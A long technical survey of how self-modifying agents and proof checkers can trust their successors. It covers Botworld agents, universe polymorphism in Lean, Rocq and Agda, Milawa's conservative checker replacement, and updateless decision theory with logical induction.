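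The agents were to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Each agent would have two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, a sophisticated but untrusted program, proposes a command and a proof that the command is at least as good as a default. The verifier, a simple program, checks the proof and outputs the proposed command, or the default if the proof fails. In a second talk with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein explain that the proposal also includes the program the robot will run next, so self-modification is one more kind of output. The goal was an agent that replaces itself with a provably safe agent of the same design.

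By January 2017 they had formalised Botworld and designed the two-part agent, but had only partly proved that the agent works. The library for model polymorphism was also unfinished. The verifier has to run a suggester it receives as data. A verified way of executing new code at run time was still a research topic, so they spliced the suggester's code into the agent's program.

Scale was another problem. A suggester's proof has to mention Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism, so inner HOL needs its own definitions of all these. The 2015 program's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein began an alternative that states as many definitions as possible as axioms. They thought the agent could be built but would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

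These figures suggest that the large-cardinal assumption did not hold the project back. The main theorem was complete in 2015, and the remaining work was getting a proof assistant to handle a world, an agent and a copy of its own logic at the same time.

Kumar told Creighton, in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been "a massive undertaking". His team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype agent would require. No finished agent seems to have followed. The agent was to use the verified prover Candle as its proof checker. Candle was still unfinished in 2017 but now exists.

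## Whether universe levels can do the work of the agents' parameter

Universe levels cannot replace the agents' κ, though type theories that treat levels as ordinary data get further than Lean does. Users of Lean, Rocq and Agda write proofs that contain an unspecified number, the universe level, and reuse each proof at any level. This number looks much like κ. If a proof assistant could prove its own kernel sound at an unspecified level, every generation of agents might reuse the proof for its successor, and nobody would need κ or a supply of large cardinals.

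### One definition for every level

The identity function returns its argument. If it accepts every type A in Type₁, its own type is "for all A in Type₁, A → A". We can apply it to Nat, which is in Type₁, but not to Type₁ itself, which is only in Type₂. A second copy for Type₂ does not accept Type₂, and so on. Universe polymorphism replaces these copies with one definition of type "for all A in Typeᵤ, A → A", where u is a level variable. Whoever uses the definition picks a level, and the kernel substitutes it for u.

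*Bounded First-Class Universe Levels in Dependent Type Theory* (Chan and Weirich, 2025) compares how the main systems do this. Lean and Rocq allow level variables only at the head of a definition or theorem. Lean users can combine these variables using successor and maximum operations. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) interprets the resulting expressions by assigning a number to each variable, so that two universes are the same if their levels agree under every assignment. Rocq instead lets users declare constraints such as u < v, although Sozeau's *Polymorphic Universes* still describes the feature as experimental.

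Users can also write Type without a level and let the checker find suitable numbers, which Rocq does using a graph of constraints. Logicians call this typical ambiguity, a term *Fuss-free cumulative universes* (2026) credits to Feferman. Typical ambiguity can make results hard to combine. One file may prove A → B and another B → C, but combining them to prove A → C fails because no choice of levels suits both proofs. The proof assistant Arend hides levels similarly, according to *Theorem prover Arend* (2026), but its checker also gives each definition its own level variables.

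Agda has a type called Level, whose elements are the levels, so "for every level" is an ordinary quantifier, like "for every number".

### A polymorphic theorem is a schema

In Lean and Rocq, "for every u" lets a user replace u with any level, but it is not part of the proposition. A user therefore cannot negate the general claim, prove it by induction on u, or assume it as a hypothesis.

Chan and Weirich give the example of function extensionality, the principle that functions with the same values are equal. Proving it for functions of two arguments requires applying the one-argument principle twice, at different levels. A Lean user who assumes the principle must therefore write two hypotheses, while a single hypothesis is enough in a theory that allows level quantifiers inside propositions.

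The soundness schema has the same form, and so does a common way of adding infinitely many universes to a theory. *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016) adds them using a separate constant Uₙ, with its own axioms, for each n. As in Lean, any one proof uses only finitely many universes.

Polymorphism of this kind adds no consistency strength. *An Order-Theoretic Analysis of Universe Polymorphism* (Hou, Angiuli and Mullanix, 2023) shows that a contradiction in any of a broad class of polymorphic theories would yield a contradiction in the ordinary theory with numbered universes.

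### The tempting argument, premise by premise

Let L be Lean's type theory and L₅ the version with five universes. Going by Werner's count, a prover with seven universes can show that everything L₅ proves about numbers is true. The argument for reusing this proof at every generation runs as follows:

1. There is a proof P, using seven universes, that L₅ is sound for arithmetic.
2. P can use the universes from Typeᵤ to Typeᵤ₊₆, with u a level variable, so it is valid for every u.
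3. Every generation can therefore use P.
4. P applies to every generation's successor.
5. So every generation can approve its successor, and no strength is lost.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, but lines 3 and 4 cannot both be true. If every generation uses full Lean, they can all use P, but P is only about L₅, so it does not apply to their successors. If the first successor uses L₅, P applies to it, but it has only five universes and cannot carry out a proof that needs seven, whatever u is.

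A soundness proof can be valid at every universe level and still be about a single checker, so the premise is false. The variable u belongs to the outer theory, where it determines how high up we build the model of L₅. L₅ itself occurs in P as data, a list of rules containing the number 5. Replacing u with u+1 moves the model up by one universe but leaves that number unchanged.

A single proof of this kind cannot let the 5 vary together with u. Lean can describe Lₙ for a variable number n, but a soundness proof for Lₙ along these lines needs about n universes, and a level in Lean cannot depend on the number n. The result is again a schema, with one proof for L₁, another for L₂, and so on.

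### Raising every level by one

Hou and colleagues prove that if a map from levels to levels preserves strict order, then applying it to every level in a derivation gives another derivation. They prove this lemma by checking each rule. The rules use levels only in comparisons, for example when Typeᵢ belongs to Typeⱼ because i < j, and an order-preserving map keeps such comparisons true.

Adding one to every level is such a map. Conor McBride bases a simple form of polymorphism on it, in which users write a definition at a fixed level and later move all of it up. *A Generalized Algebraic Theory for Type Theory with Explicit Universe Polymorphism* (2026) goes further by having no name for a lowest level. Its levels are built from variables using a next-level operation and a maximum.

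This is the property that made the naive descending sequence inconsistent, where k+1 took the place of k. It also rules out a plan that looks attractive for universes. Let U₁ be the type theory with the universes at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, U₂ the theory with those at levels 2, 3, 4 and so on, and so forth. Each theory is part of the one before, and there is no last one. An agent might hope to give up its lowest universe at each handover and never run out. Hou and colleagues do not discuss trust between theories, but their lemma, extended to a theory with natural numbers, implies that the plan fails:

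1. Suppose that U₁ proves Con(U₂).
2. Raise every level in the proof by one. The result is a proof in U₂.
3. Con(U₂) is a sentence about numbers, so its meaning does not depend on the level. U₂ therefore proves Con(U₂).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U₂ is inconsistent, and so is U₁, which contains it.

Taking one universe away from an infinite supply leaves just as many, so the agent gives up nothing in the handover, and the handover cannot produce trust. Line 3 has a practical counterpart in Rocq. The talk *Algebraic Universes and Variances for All* (2025) describes work that lets Rocq ignore levels that make no difference. For example, "0 = 1 for natural numbers" is the same proposition at levels i and j.

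### Where the number falls in Tκ

The table compares a level variable with the numbers that the agent theorists use.

| Number | Rule of trust for a sentence φ | Does a proof remain a proof when the number goes up by one? |
|---|---|---|
| Universe level u | none | yes |
| Index k in the naive sequence | □ₖ₊₁φ → φ | yes |
| κ in Tκ | κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]) | not always |

In the naive sequence, the number is attached to the provability predicate because each generation uses a different theory. In Tκ, all generations use the same theory, so the number appears in the conclusion instead of on the predicate.

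The last entry in the table is an inference from the axiom of Tκ. Substituting κ+1 for κ in that axiom changes the condition to κ+1 > 0, which always holds, and changes κ−1 in the conclusion to (κ+1)−1, which is κ. The formula inside the box is data, so it does not change. The result is □φ → φ, without any condition. By Löb's theorem, Tκ cannot prove all sentences of this form.

So a universe level can be raised freely, but raising it never removes a box, whereas lowering κ removes one, though only when κ > 0.

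Model polymorphism's parameter t, which counts large cardinals, avoids the other weakness of level variables. It is an ordinary number, so a theorem of HOL can begin "for all t", and a prover can reason about that theorem as a single sentence. Universe levels would also have to be ordinary data to allow this.

### Levels as ordinary data

Kovács (2021), in *Generalized Universe Hierarchies and First-Class Universe Levels*, designs type theories of this kind. The levels may come from any set with a transitive, well-founded ordering, such as the natural numbers. Functions can compute levels, and proofs can use induction on them. (When Kovács was writing, Agda's Level type did not allow such induction.)

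He proves these theories consistent in an outer theory with two universes, Set₀ and Set₁, and a principle called induction-recursion. This principle defines a type of codes together with a function El that turns each code into a type. We cannot define the codes first and El afterwards. The code for the function type "for all x in A, B(x)" contains a code for A and, for every x in El(A), a code for B(x). El must therefore already work on the code for A. The consistency proof has five steps:

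1. Suppose we have defined the universes below level i. Let U(i) be the type of codes for the empty type, the truth values, all function types built from these codes, and each universe below i.
2. Because the levels are well-founded, recursion along the ordering repeats step 1 for every level. This gives a function U that takes any level to its universe.
3. Every U(i) is a type in Set₀, however many levels there are.
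4. Interpret each type of the inner theory at level i as a code in U(i), and each term as an element of the decoded type.
5. The inner empty type becomes the outer empty type. An inner proof of a contradiction at level i would therefore give an element of the outer empty type, which has none.

The level i in step 5 is a variable, so if the levels are the natural numbers, the outer theory proves in one theorem that all finite hierarchies of this kind are consistent. Lean cannot do this for its own finite versions, but in Kovács's construction U(n) makes sense for a variable n.

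Chan and Weirich define a similar function directly, with native universes. Given k and n, it returns the universe n levels above k. All its values must belong to a common universe, so the theory needs a universe above all the finite levels. The function also calls itself at a higher level each time, so a checker can no longer expand it into copies at fixed levels.

The outer theory still does not prove itself consistent. It has induction-recursion, which the inner theory lacks. If we added induction-recursion to the inner theory, Kovács's model would no longer interpret it. By Gödel's theorem, the outer theory could not then supply another model unless the outer theory was inconsistent.

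Kovács does not consider agents, but his result shows that an agent that starts with induction-recursion can approve a successor that has a universe for every natural number but lacks induction-recursion. To build its own successor with a smaller hierarchy, this second agent has to choose a finite number of universes, just as an agent at T+ω has to choose a finite stage.

Kovács's Agda formalisation omits some long proofs about equality. Chan and Weirich have fully checked a consistency proof for a smaller theory with levels as data, in fewer than 1,600 lines of Lean. Their theory's levels can include ω, ω+1 and so on, above all the natural numbers, so Lean proves the consistency of a theory with more universes than Lean has. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because their theory has only functions, an empty type, universes and levels, with no type of natural numbers. The number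 of universes is therefore a good measure of strength only for theories that are otherwise alike.

### Why "every level" always has a bound

Even when levels are data, one cannot define the identity function for all levels at once. The type "for every level i and every A in U(i), A → A" would have to belong to a universe above every i. Kovács points out that the remedy is to add more levels. With a universe at level ω, a definition can cover all finite levels, but not level ω or anything above it.

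Agda has such a universe, Setω. Agda's *Universe Levels* explains that Setω is the first universe in another infinite hierarchy, and that users cannot quantify over this hierarchy. Allowing them to do so would require a further universe, Set2ω, and then others above it, so the developers decided to stop there. Agda has an option that makes Setω an element of itself, but it makes Agda inconsistent.

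Erik Palmgren's super universes and Anton Setzer's Mahlo universe provide many more levels at once. Both use universe operators, which take any family of types and return a universe that contains all of them. A super universe is closed under such an operator, so we can start from the natural numbers, apply the operator to get one universe, apply it again to get the next, then collect the universes reached so far into a family and apply the operator to that family.

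A Mahlo universe M has a stronger property. For every function f that takes families of types in M to families of types in M, there is a universe inside M that is closed under f. *Interpretation of Inaccessible Sets in Martin-Löf Type Theory with One Mahlo Universe* (2024) uses this to build a super universe in two steps:

1. Let y be any family of types in M, and let f be the function whose value is always y. A universe closed under f contains all the types in y.
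2. Let g be the function that takes each y to the universe from step 1. This is a universe operator. Since g also takes families in M to families in M, there is a universe inside M that is closed under g, and this is a super universe.

If a way of climbing to ever higher universes can be described as a function on M, then M contains a universe closed under that function. Kovács notes that super universes and Mahlo universes are strong enough for hierarchies with infinitely many levels. He used induction-recursion instead because he did not know how to use them to make a type exactly match its copy in a higher universe.

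A prover with a Mahlo universe can approve successors with far longer universe hierarchies than Lean's, but it still cannot approve a successor that uses the prover's own theory. The first handover therefore loses less strength, but the last agent in the chain still has no successor it can approve.

### Hierarchies with no lowest level

In 1952, Hao Wang described a hierarchy with no lowest level. In ordinary simple type theory, level 0 contains individuals, level 1 contains sets of individuals, level 2 contains sets of those sets, and so on. Axioms of comprehension ensure that every condition on the objects at one level defines a set at the next. Wang added a level for every negative integer, so his theory has no individuals, and every level consists of sets of objects from the level below.

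This theory of negative types is consistent if ordinary type theory is. A contradiction would use finitely many axioms, which mention finitely many levels. If the lowest of these is −7, adding 7 to every level turns the contradiction into one in ordinary type theory.

By the same method, Hou and colleagues show that a type theory with a universe for every integer is consistent if the usual one is. The negative levels have a practical use, since an identity function for the types in Type₀ can be applied to Type₋₁ without polymorphism. Hou and colleagues conclude that the levels in a type theory's syntax need not be well-founded, as long as no universe contains itself.

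A descending hierarchy with no end is therefore possible, but it is not a sequence of theories that trust one another. The shift argument applies here too, although this is an inference and not a claim by Wang or by Hou and colleagues. Let N₀ be the theory with levels 0, −1, −2 and so on, and N₁ the theory with levels −1, −2, −3 and so on. Both have an axiom of infinity at each level, so they can do arithmetic. If N₀ proved N₁ consistent, lowering every level in the proof by one would give a proof in N₁ of the same statement. N₁ would then prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. N₀ therefore cannot trust N₁ even in the weak sense of proving it consistent.

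The theory also cannot prove some facts about its own structure. Logic Matters' *Negative Type Theory* (2007) points out that every level has infinitely many members, even without an axiom of infinity. Level 0 contains the empty set, the singleton of level −1's empty set, the singleton of the singleton of level −2's empty set, and so on. But Wang's theory does not prove the single sentence "level 0 is infinite". A proof would mention only finitely many levels, and renumbering them would give a proof in ordinary type theory without the axiom of infinity, where every level may be finite. Wang's theory proves that level 0 has at least one member, at least two, and so on, but again it does not prove the generalisation.

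Nor can the theory express well-foundedness. Call a set well-founded if every chain that leads from it to a member, then to a member of that member, and so on, eventually stops. Hazen (2002), in *Yablo, Mirimanoff, and Negative Types*, discusses a paradox that Stephen Yablo suggested:

1. For each level, collect all the well-founded sets of that level into a set W one level up.
2. W is well-founded, because all its members are.
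3. W therefore belongs to the corresponding set one level higher, and the corresponding set one level lower belongs to W.
4. This gives a chain of such sets that descends forever, so W is not well-founded.

The theory is consistent if ordinary type theory is, so Hazen concludes that the theory's language cannot express "is a well-founded set" at a given level. If it could, comprehension would produce W.

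*Negative Types* (Forster 2002) adds that every model of the theory is nonstandard: level n+1 cannot have as many members as level n has subsets for every n. If it did, each level would be strictly larger than the one below it, and the sizes would form an infinite descending sequence. The axiom of choice rules this out, because it makes the sizes of sets well-ordered. (Forster's own proof is different.) An infinite sequence of theories with full trust also has only nonstandard models, but some of those theories' theorems about numbers are false. Wang's theory of negative types does not have this defect, because renumbering the levels turns each of its arithmetical theorems into a theorem of ordinary type theory.

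Negative types lack an axiom at each level about proofs at the level below. Comprehension at level n is about the objects of level n−1, not about what the axioms for those objects prove. Adding a soundness schema for the levels below to each level would recreate the naive sequence and its inconsistency. Making each schema conditional on a check of the particular number n, as Herreshoff did, would let the theories trust one another, but the trust would come from the condition, since PA with the same conditional axioms works just as well without types.

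Neither consistency proof covers a theory that combines the two ideas, so that levels are data and there is no lowest one. The proof by Hou and colleagues needs every derivation to mention only finitely many levels, which is no longer enough once a single term can range over all of them. Kovács needs the levels to be well-founded to define his universes by recursion, and so do Chan and Weirich. Even if someone found a different consistency proof, the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh would still rule out an endless descent of Π¹₁-sound theories with Π¹₁-trust at every step.

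## Accepting a successor without proving its theory sound

Every construction so far requires a prover to prove, before handing over to a successor, that the successor's theorems are true, or at least that its theory is consistent. A prover can instead accept a new proof checker on the weaker condition that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. The theorem prover Milawa uses this method, called conservative replacement.

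Let T be the old checker's theory, let □ stand for provability in T, and let C be the new checker. The two demands are:

- **Soundness:** if C accepts a proof of φ, then φ.
- **Conservativity:** if C accepts a proof of φ, then □φ.

Conservativity requires only that every statement C accepts be provable in T, not that it be true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle to proving conservativity in T. If C is an exact copy of the old checker, conservativity is trivial, while the soundness of C is T's own soundness schema, which T cannot prove in full if it is consistent.

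### How Milawa replaces its checker

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis 2009) describes Milawa as a simplified relative of ACL2, a prover that engineers use to verify hardware. Milawa's logic is about natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and it has recursive functions and induction over the ordinals below ε₀. Nearly every function in the logic is also a Lisp program, so Milawa can both run a proof checker and prove theorems about it.

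The original checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how a user replaces it:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. The kernel passes the same definition to Lisp, so that the function can run.
2. The user states the new checker's fidelity claim: for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a Level 1 proof of the same formula.
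3. The user proves this claim, and the current checker checks the proof.
4. The user gives the command "switch". The kernel confirms that the fidelity claim is among its theorems, and from then on it runs the new checker.

For example, Level 1 needs three lines to infer "B or A" from "A or B": the given formula, the axiom "not A, or A", and an application of the cut rule to both. Level 2 does it in one step. To justify the new step, Davis wrote a function that turns any Level 1 proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A", and proved that the function always works. With such a function for every new kind of step, the fidelity claim follows by induction on the length of the alleged proof. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because it is enough to know that it exists.

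Milawa has eleven levels. A single step at Level 11 can apply a series of proof-search procedures, and a Level 1 proof of its fidelity would be too big for any computer Davis had. So he added a few rules at a time and used each level to check the fidelity of the next. Level 2 adds 26 rules, and the proof of its fidelity takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult proof. They could not construct it at Level 1, and checking it took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11.

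In a 1995 survey, Harrison found no evidence that this kind of reflection ever makes an infeasible proof technique feasible, although he granted that it can save a lot of time. Milawa's figures seem to contradict this, but part of the difficulty arises because Milawa needs each proof as a complete object, whereas HOL Light can discard the intermediate steps as it goes.

Davis used the Level 11 prover to find all these proofs before he had verified the prover. This did no harm, because a program then translated the proofs into a form that the lower levels could check. He did not want to rely on the prover to verify itself, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

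### One soundness proof for every later checker

Given fidelity, trusting Level 1 is enough to trust Level 11, but Milawa cannot prove that Level 1's theorems are true. Davis thought Level 1 simple enough for mathematicians to judge by reading it. Myreen and Davis later proved it sound in HOL4. HOL is considerably stronger than Milawa's logic. In particular, it proves that the ordinals below ε₀ are well-founded, which Milawa's induction rule needs.

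They then proved that whatever function the kernel (about 2,000 lines of Lisp) is using as its proof checker accepts only formulas that the rules of the logic can prove. The kernel's test of the fidelity claim is enough to preserve this property through a switch to a new checker. Finally, they connected this result to Jitawa, a Lisp system whose machine code they had already verified. This proved that, whatever the input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. The proof assumes that the computer provides enough memory, that the run ends, and that the processor behaves like their model.

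"Whatever the input" includes every possible switch command, so a single proof in a stronger theory covers all later checkers, including those not yet written. The work revealed two minor bugs in Milawa, neither of which affected soundness.

### Why strength stays constant

The fidelity claim guarantees only that a new checker adds no theorems. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe but useless. Milawa loses no theorems because each new checker also accepts the proof steps of the levels below. Level 1 and Level 11 therefore have the same theorems.

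Goodstein's theorem illustrates how Milawa differs from the hierarchy PA+n. Milawa accepts a recursive function once the user has assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each call and proved that the ordinals decrease from each call to the next. The standard proof of Goodstein's theorem supplies such ordinals, so Milawa should be able to approve the Goodstein machine at Level 1, at Level 11, or after a thousand more switches.

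The process can go on for any number of generations, because each switch preserves what the next one needs:

1. Suppose that the current checker accepts only theorems of Level 1.
2. It has accepted a proof of the new checker's fidelity claim, so this claim is a theorem of Level 1.
3. The theorems of Level 1 are true. So the new checker, too, accepts only theorems of Level 1.

Line 3 relies on Level 1 being sound, not just consistent. For example, let T be PA plus ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but unsound. T proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that T itself proves every formula. T therefore proves the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1. A prover based on T could replace a consistent checker with an inconsistent one without breaking any rule.

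A stricter fidelity claim would avoid this. The kernel could require a computable function g and a proof that whenever the new checker accepts x, Level 1 accepts g(x) as a proof of the same formula. This claim is a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves only true Π1 sentences. The functions Davis wrote for his derived rules are translations of this sort.

### What the agent still cannot prove

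Suppose agent A1 uses the theory T and has proved that the checker of its successor A0 is conservative over T. A1 can then conclude that A0 acts only when T proves the action safe. It still can't conclude that the action is safe, because that requires the same instance of T's soundness schema that A1 lacked in the first place.

Nobody proves that step inside Milawa either. After a switch, the kernel adds φ to its list of theorems whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ. This is a rule of the program, like Nuprl's reflection rule when a user applies it without hypotheses. People supply the justification. Kookamara, the site that hosts Milawa's documentation, calls the original checker A and the next one B, and says we can trust B "since we trust A".

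A designer could build the same kind of rule into an agent, allowing it to construct any successor that acts only on proofs, provided that the agent had proved the successor's checker conservative. Someone who believes that T is sound could then show that every generation acts safely. The agent could not show this, so its own standard of proof would require it to reject the successor that the rule permits. It also could not justify a change to the rule. This resembles the operating system with a fixed update mechanism, except that the proof checker can become faster.

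### The syntactic test and the semantic test

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would work like Milawa but use a semantic test for new checkers. The user would have to prove that every proposition the new checker accepts is true, whereas Milawa's syntactic test compares what two checkers can prove. Fallenstein and Kumar leave the practical comparison of the two tests for future work.

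A semantic test could admit a checker whose new axioms prove something new, which the syntactic test never can. But the semantic test requires a proof of truth, and some theory has to supply it. The table applies both tests to a prover that starts with PA+1.

| Theory of the new checker | Syntactic test, proved in PA+1 | Semantic test, proved in PA+1 | Semantic test, proved in PA+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
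| PA | passes | passes | passes |
| PA+1, with faster code | passes | fails | passes |
| PA+2 | fails | fails | passes |

In the third column, as in all the earlier hierarchies, the prover can approve only a theory weaker than its own. It cannot even approve a faster version of itself. A stronger checker can pass the semantic test only if whoever applies the test has a still stronger theory, such as PA+3 here or HOL with inaccessible cardinals in Fallenstein and Kumar's project. If the new checker later judges its own successors, their theories must again get weaker at each step.

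Myreen and Davis used a semantic argument from outside Milawa to justify an extension to it. Milawa normally requires a proof that a newly defined function terminates. They proved in HOL that this requirement is unnecessary when every recursive call is the last thing the function does. The switch command could not have made this change, since it replaces only the proof checker, not the rule for definitions. They kept the extension out of the kernel because it could let Milawa run forever, and their final theorem assumes that each run ends.

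### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that does not act on proofs does not need the soundness schema. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. They define trust in terms of an agent's preferences rather than what it can prove. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying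 is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would have wanted to modify itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to modify itself.

UDT 1.1, one of two versions Dai proposed, chooses a whole policy at once, which is a complete table of responses to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has the same utility as one that behaves identically without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later reasoning for the agent to rely on.

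An agent using UDT 1.0 picks each response separately and may be uncertain about its other responses, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and cannot remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability above 2/3, red looks better than green. Such an agent would like to force its other choice to be green.

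A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude problems of this kind. In a simple version, Demski and colleagues assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it assumes that the agent already thinks well of its own decisions. Their main theorem has five assumptions instead:

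- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modification forces one response to one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing a response is worth as much as only pretending to force it and learning that the agent will respond that way anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent knows only that its other response will come from maximising expected utility over pairs of responses, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair it could name.
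- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose.

Now suppose that on observing o, the agent could modify itself so that it will respond to another observation o′ with the action a.

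1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as an ordinary action at o together with the knowledge that it will do a at o′.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action at o and any action at o′.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o, given that the response to o′ will come from maximising over pairs.
4. By Action Coordination, this response is the one that UDT 1.0 would choose at o′.
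5. The agent is already certain that it will choose that response, so the condition adds nothing. The self-modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o.

Line 3 is the step that requires trust. The agent infers "this response will be good" from "my procedure will choose this response", much as A1 tried to infer "the action is safe" from "A0 has a proof". Löb's theorem prevents A1 from proving that its inference is valid, whereas Demski and colleagues assume that line 3 holds. They admit that this is a strong assumption, because the agent must know, or overestimate, how good its future choice will be, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle that an agent should not have to predict its successor's actions.

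The theorem also does not rule out self-modification. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, and the theorem does not specify how it breaks ties. The authors describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

### Self-trust in logical inductors

The proof uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and a real agent may not have time to work these out. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while another program supplies it with the theorems of some theory, such as PA. By definition, no efficiently computable strategy for betting on the sentences at these probabilities can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

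Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an inductor comes to trust its later self. Let Pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows". If the inductor supposes that it will one day give φ a probability above 90%, it already gives φ a probability of about 90% or more on that supposition.

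This resembles □φ → φ, and a sentence like the one in Löb's proof could be a counterexample if the threshold were sharp. Let χ be the sentence "on day f(n), the probability of χ is at most p". If that probability is above p, χ is false, so on that supposition χ should have probability 0 instead of p. The exact theorem avoids this problem by using a gradual threshold. A probability barely above p hardly counts as exceeding it, and the inductor can keep its probability for χ very close to p.

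The property holds only in the limit and guarantees nothing about any particular day. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which acts on its earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A second problem is that the agent's "observation" now has to include its whole belief state, and a sentence describing that state is far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the second problem. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a theorem about self-modification. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions on the inductor's beliefs would be enough.

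Logical strength still has some meaning for a logical inductor. In the limit, the inductor becomes certain of exactly the theorems of the theory that supplies its proofs. If that theory is PA, it becomes certain that the Goodstein sequence from each particular number reaches 0, but its probability for Goodstein's theorem itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Later versions of the inductor are no weaker, because they receive theorems from the same theory. On any one day, however, its beliefs are not closed under logical inference, so they have no proof-theoretic ordinal or consistency strength.

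Strength has no clear meaning for the agents in the theorem about UDT 1.0, because their probabilities are not tied to a formal theory. The quality of their choices could decline from one decision to the next, but Faith in Joint Argmax assumes that they do not expect it to.
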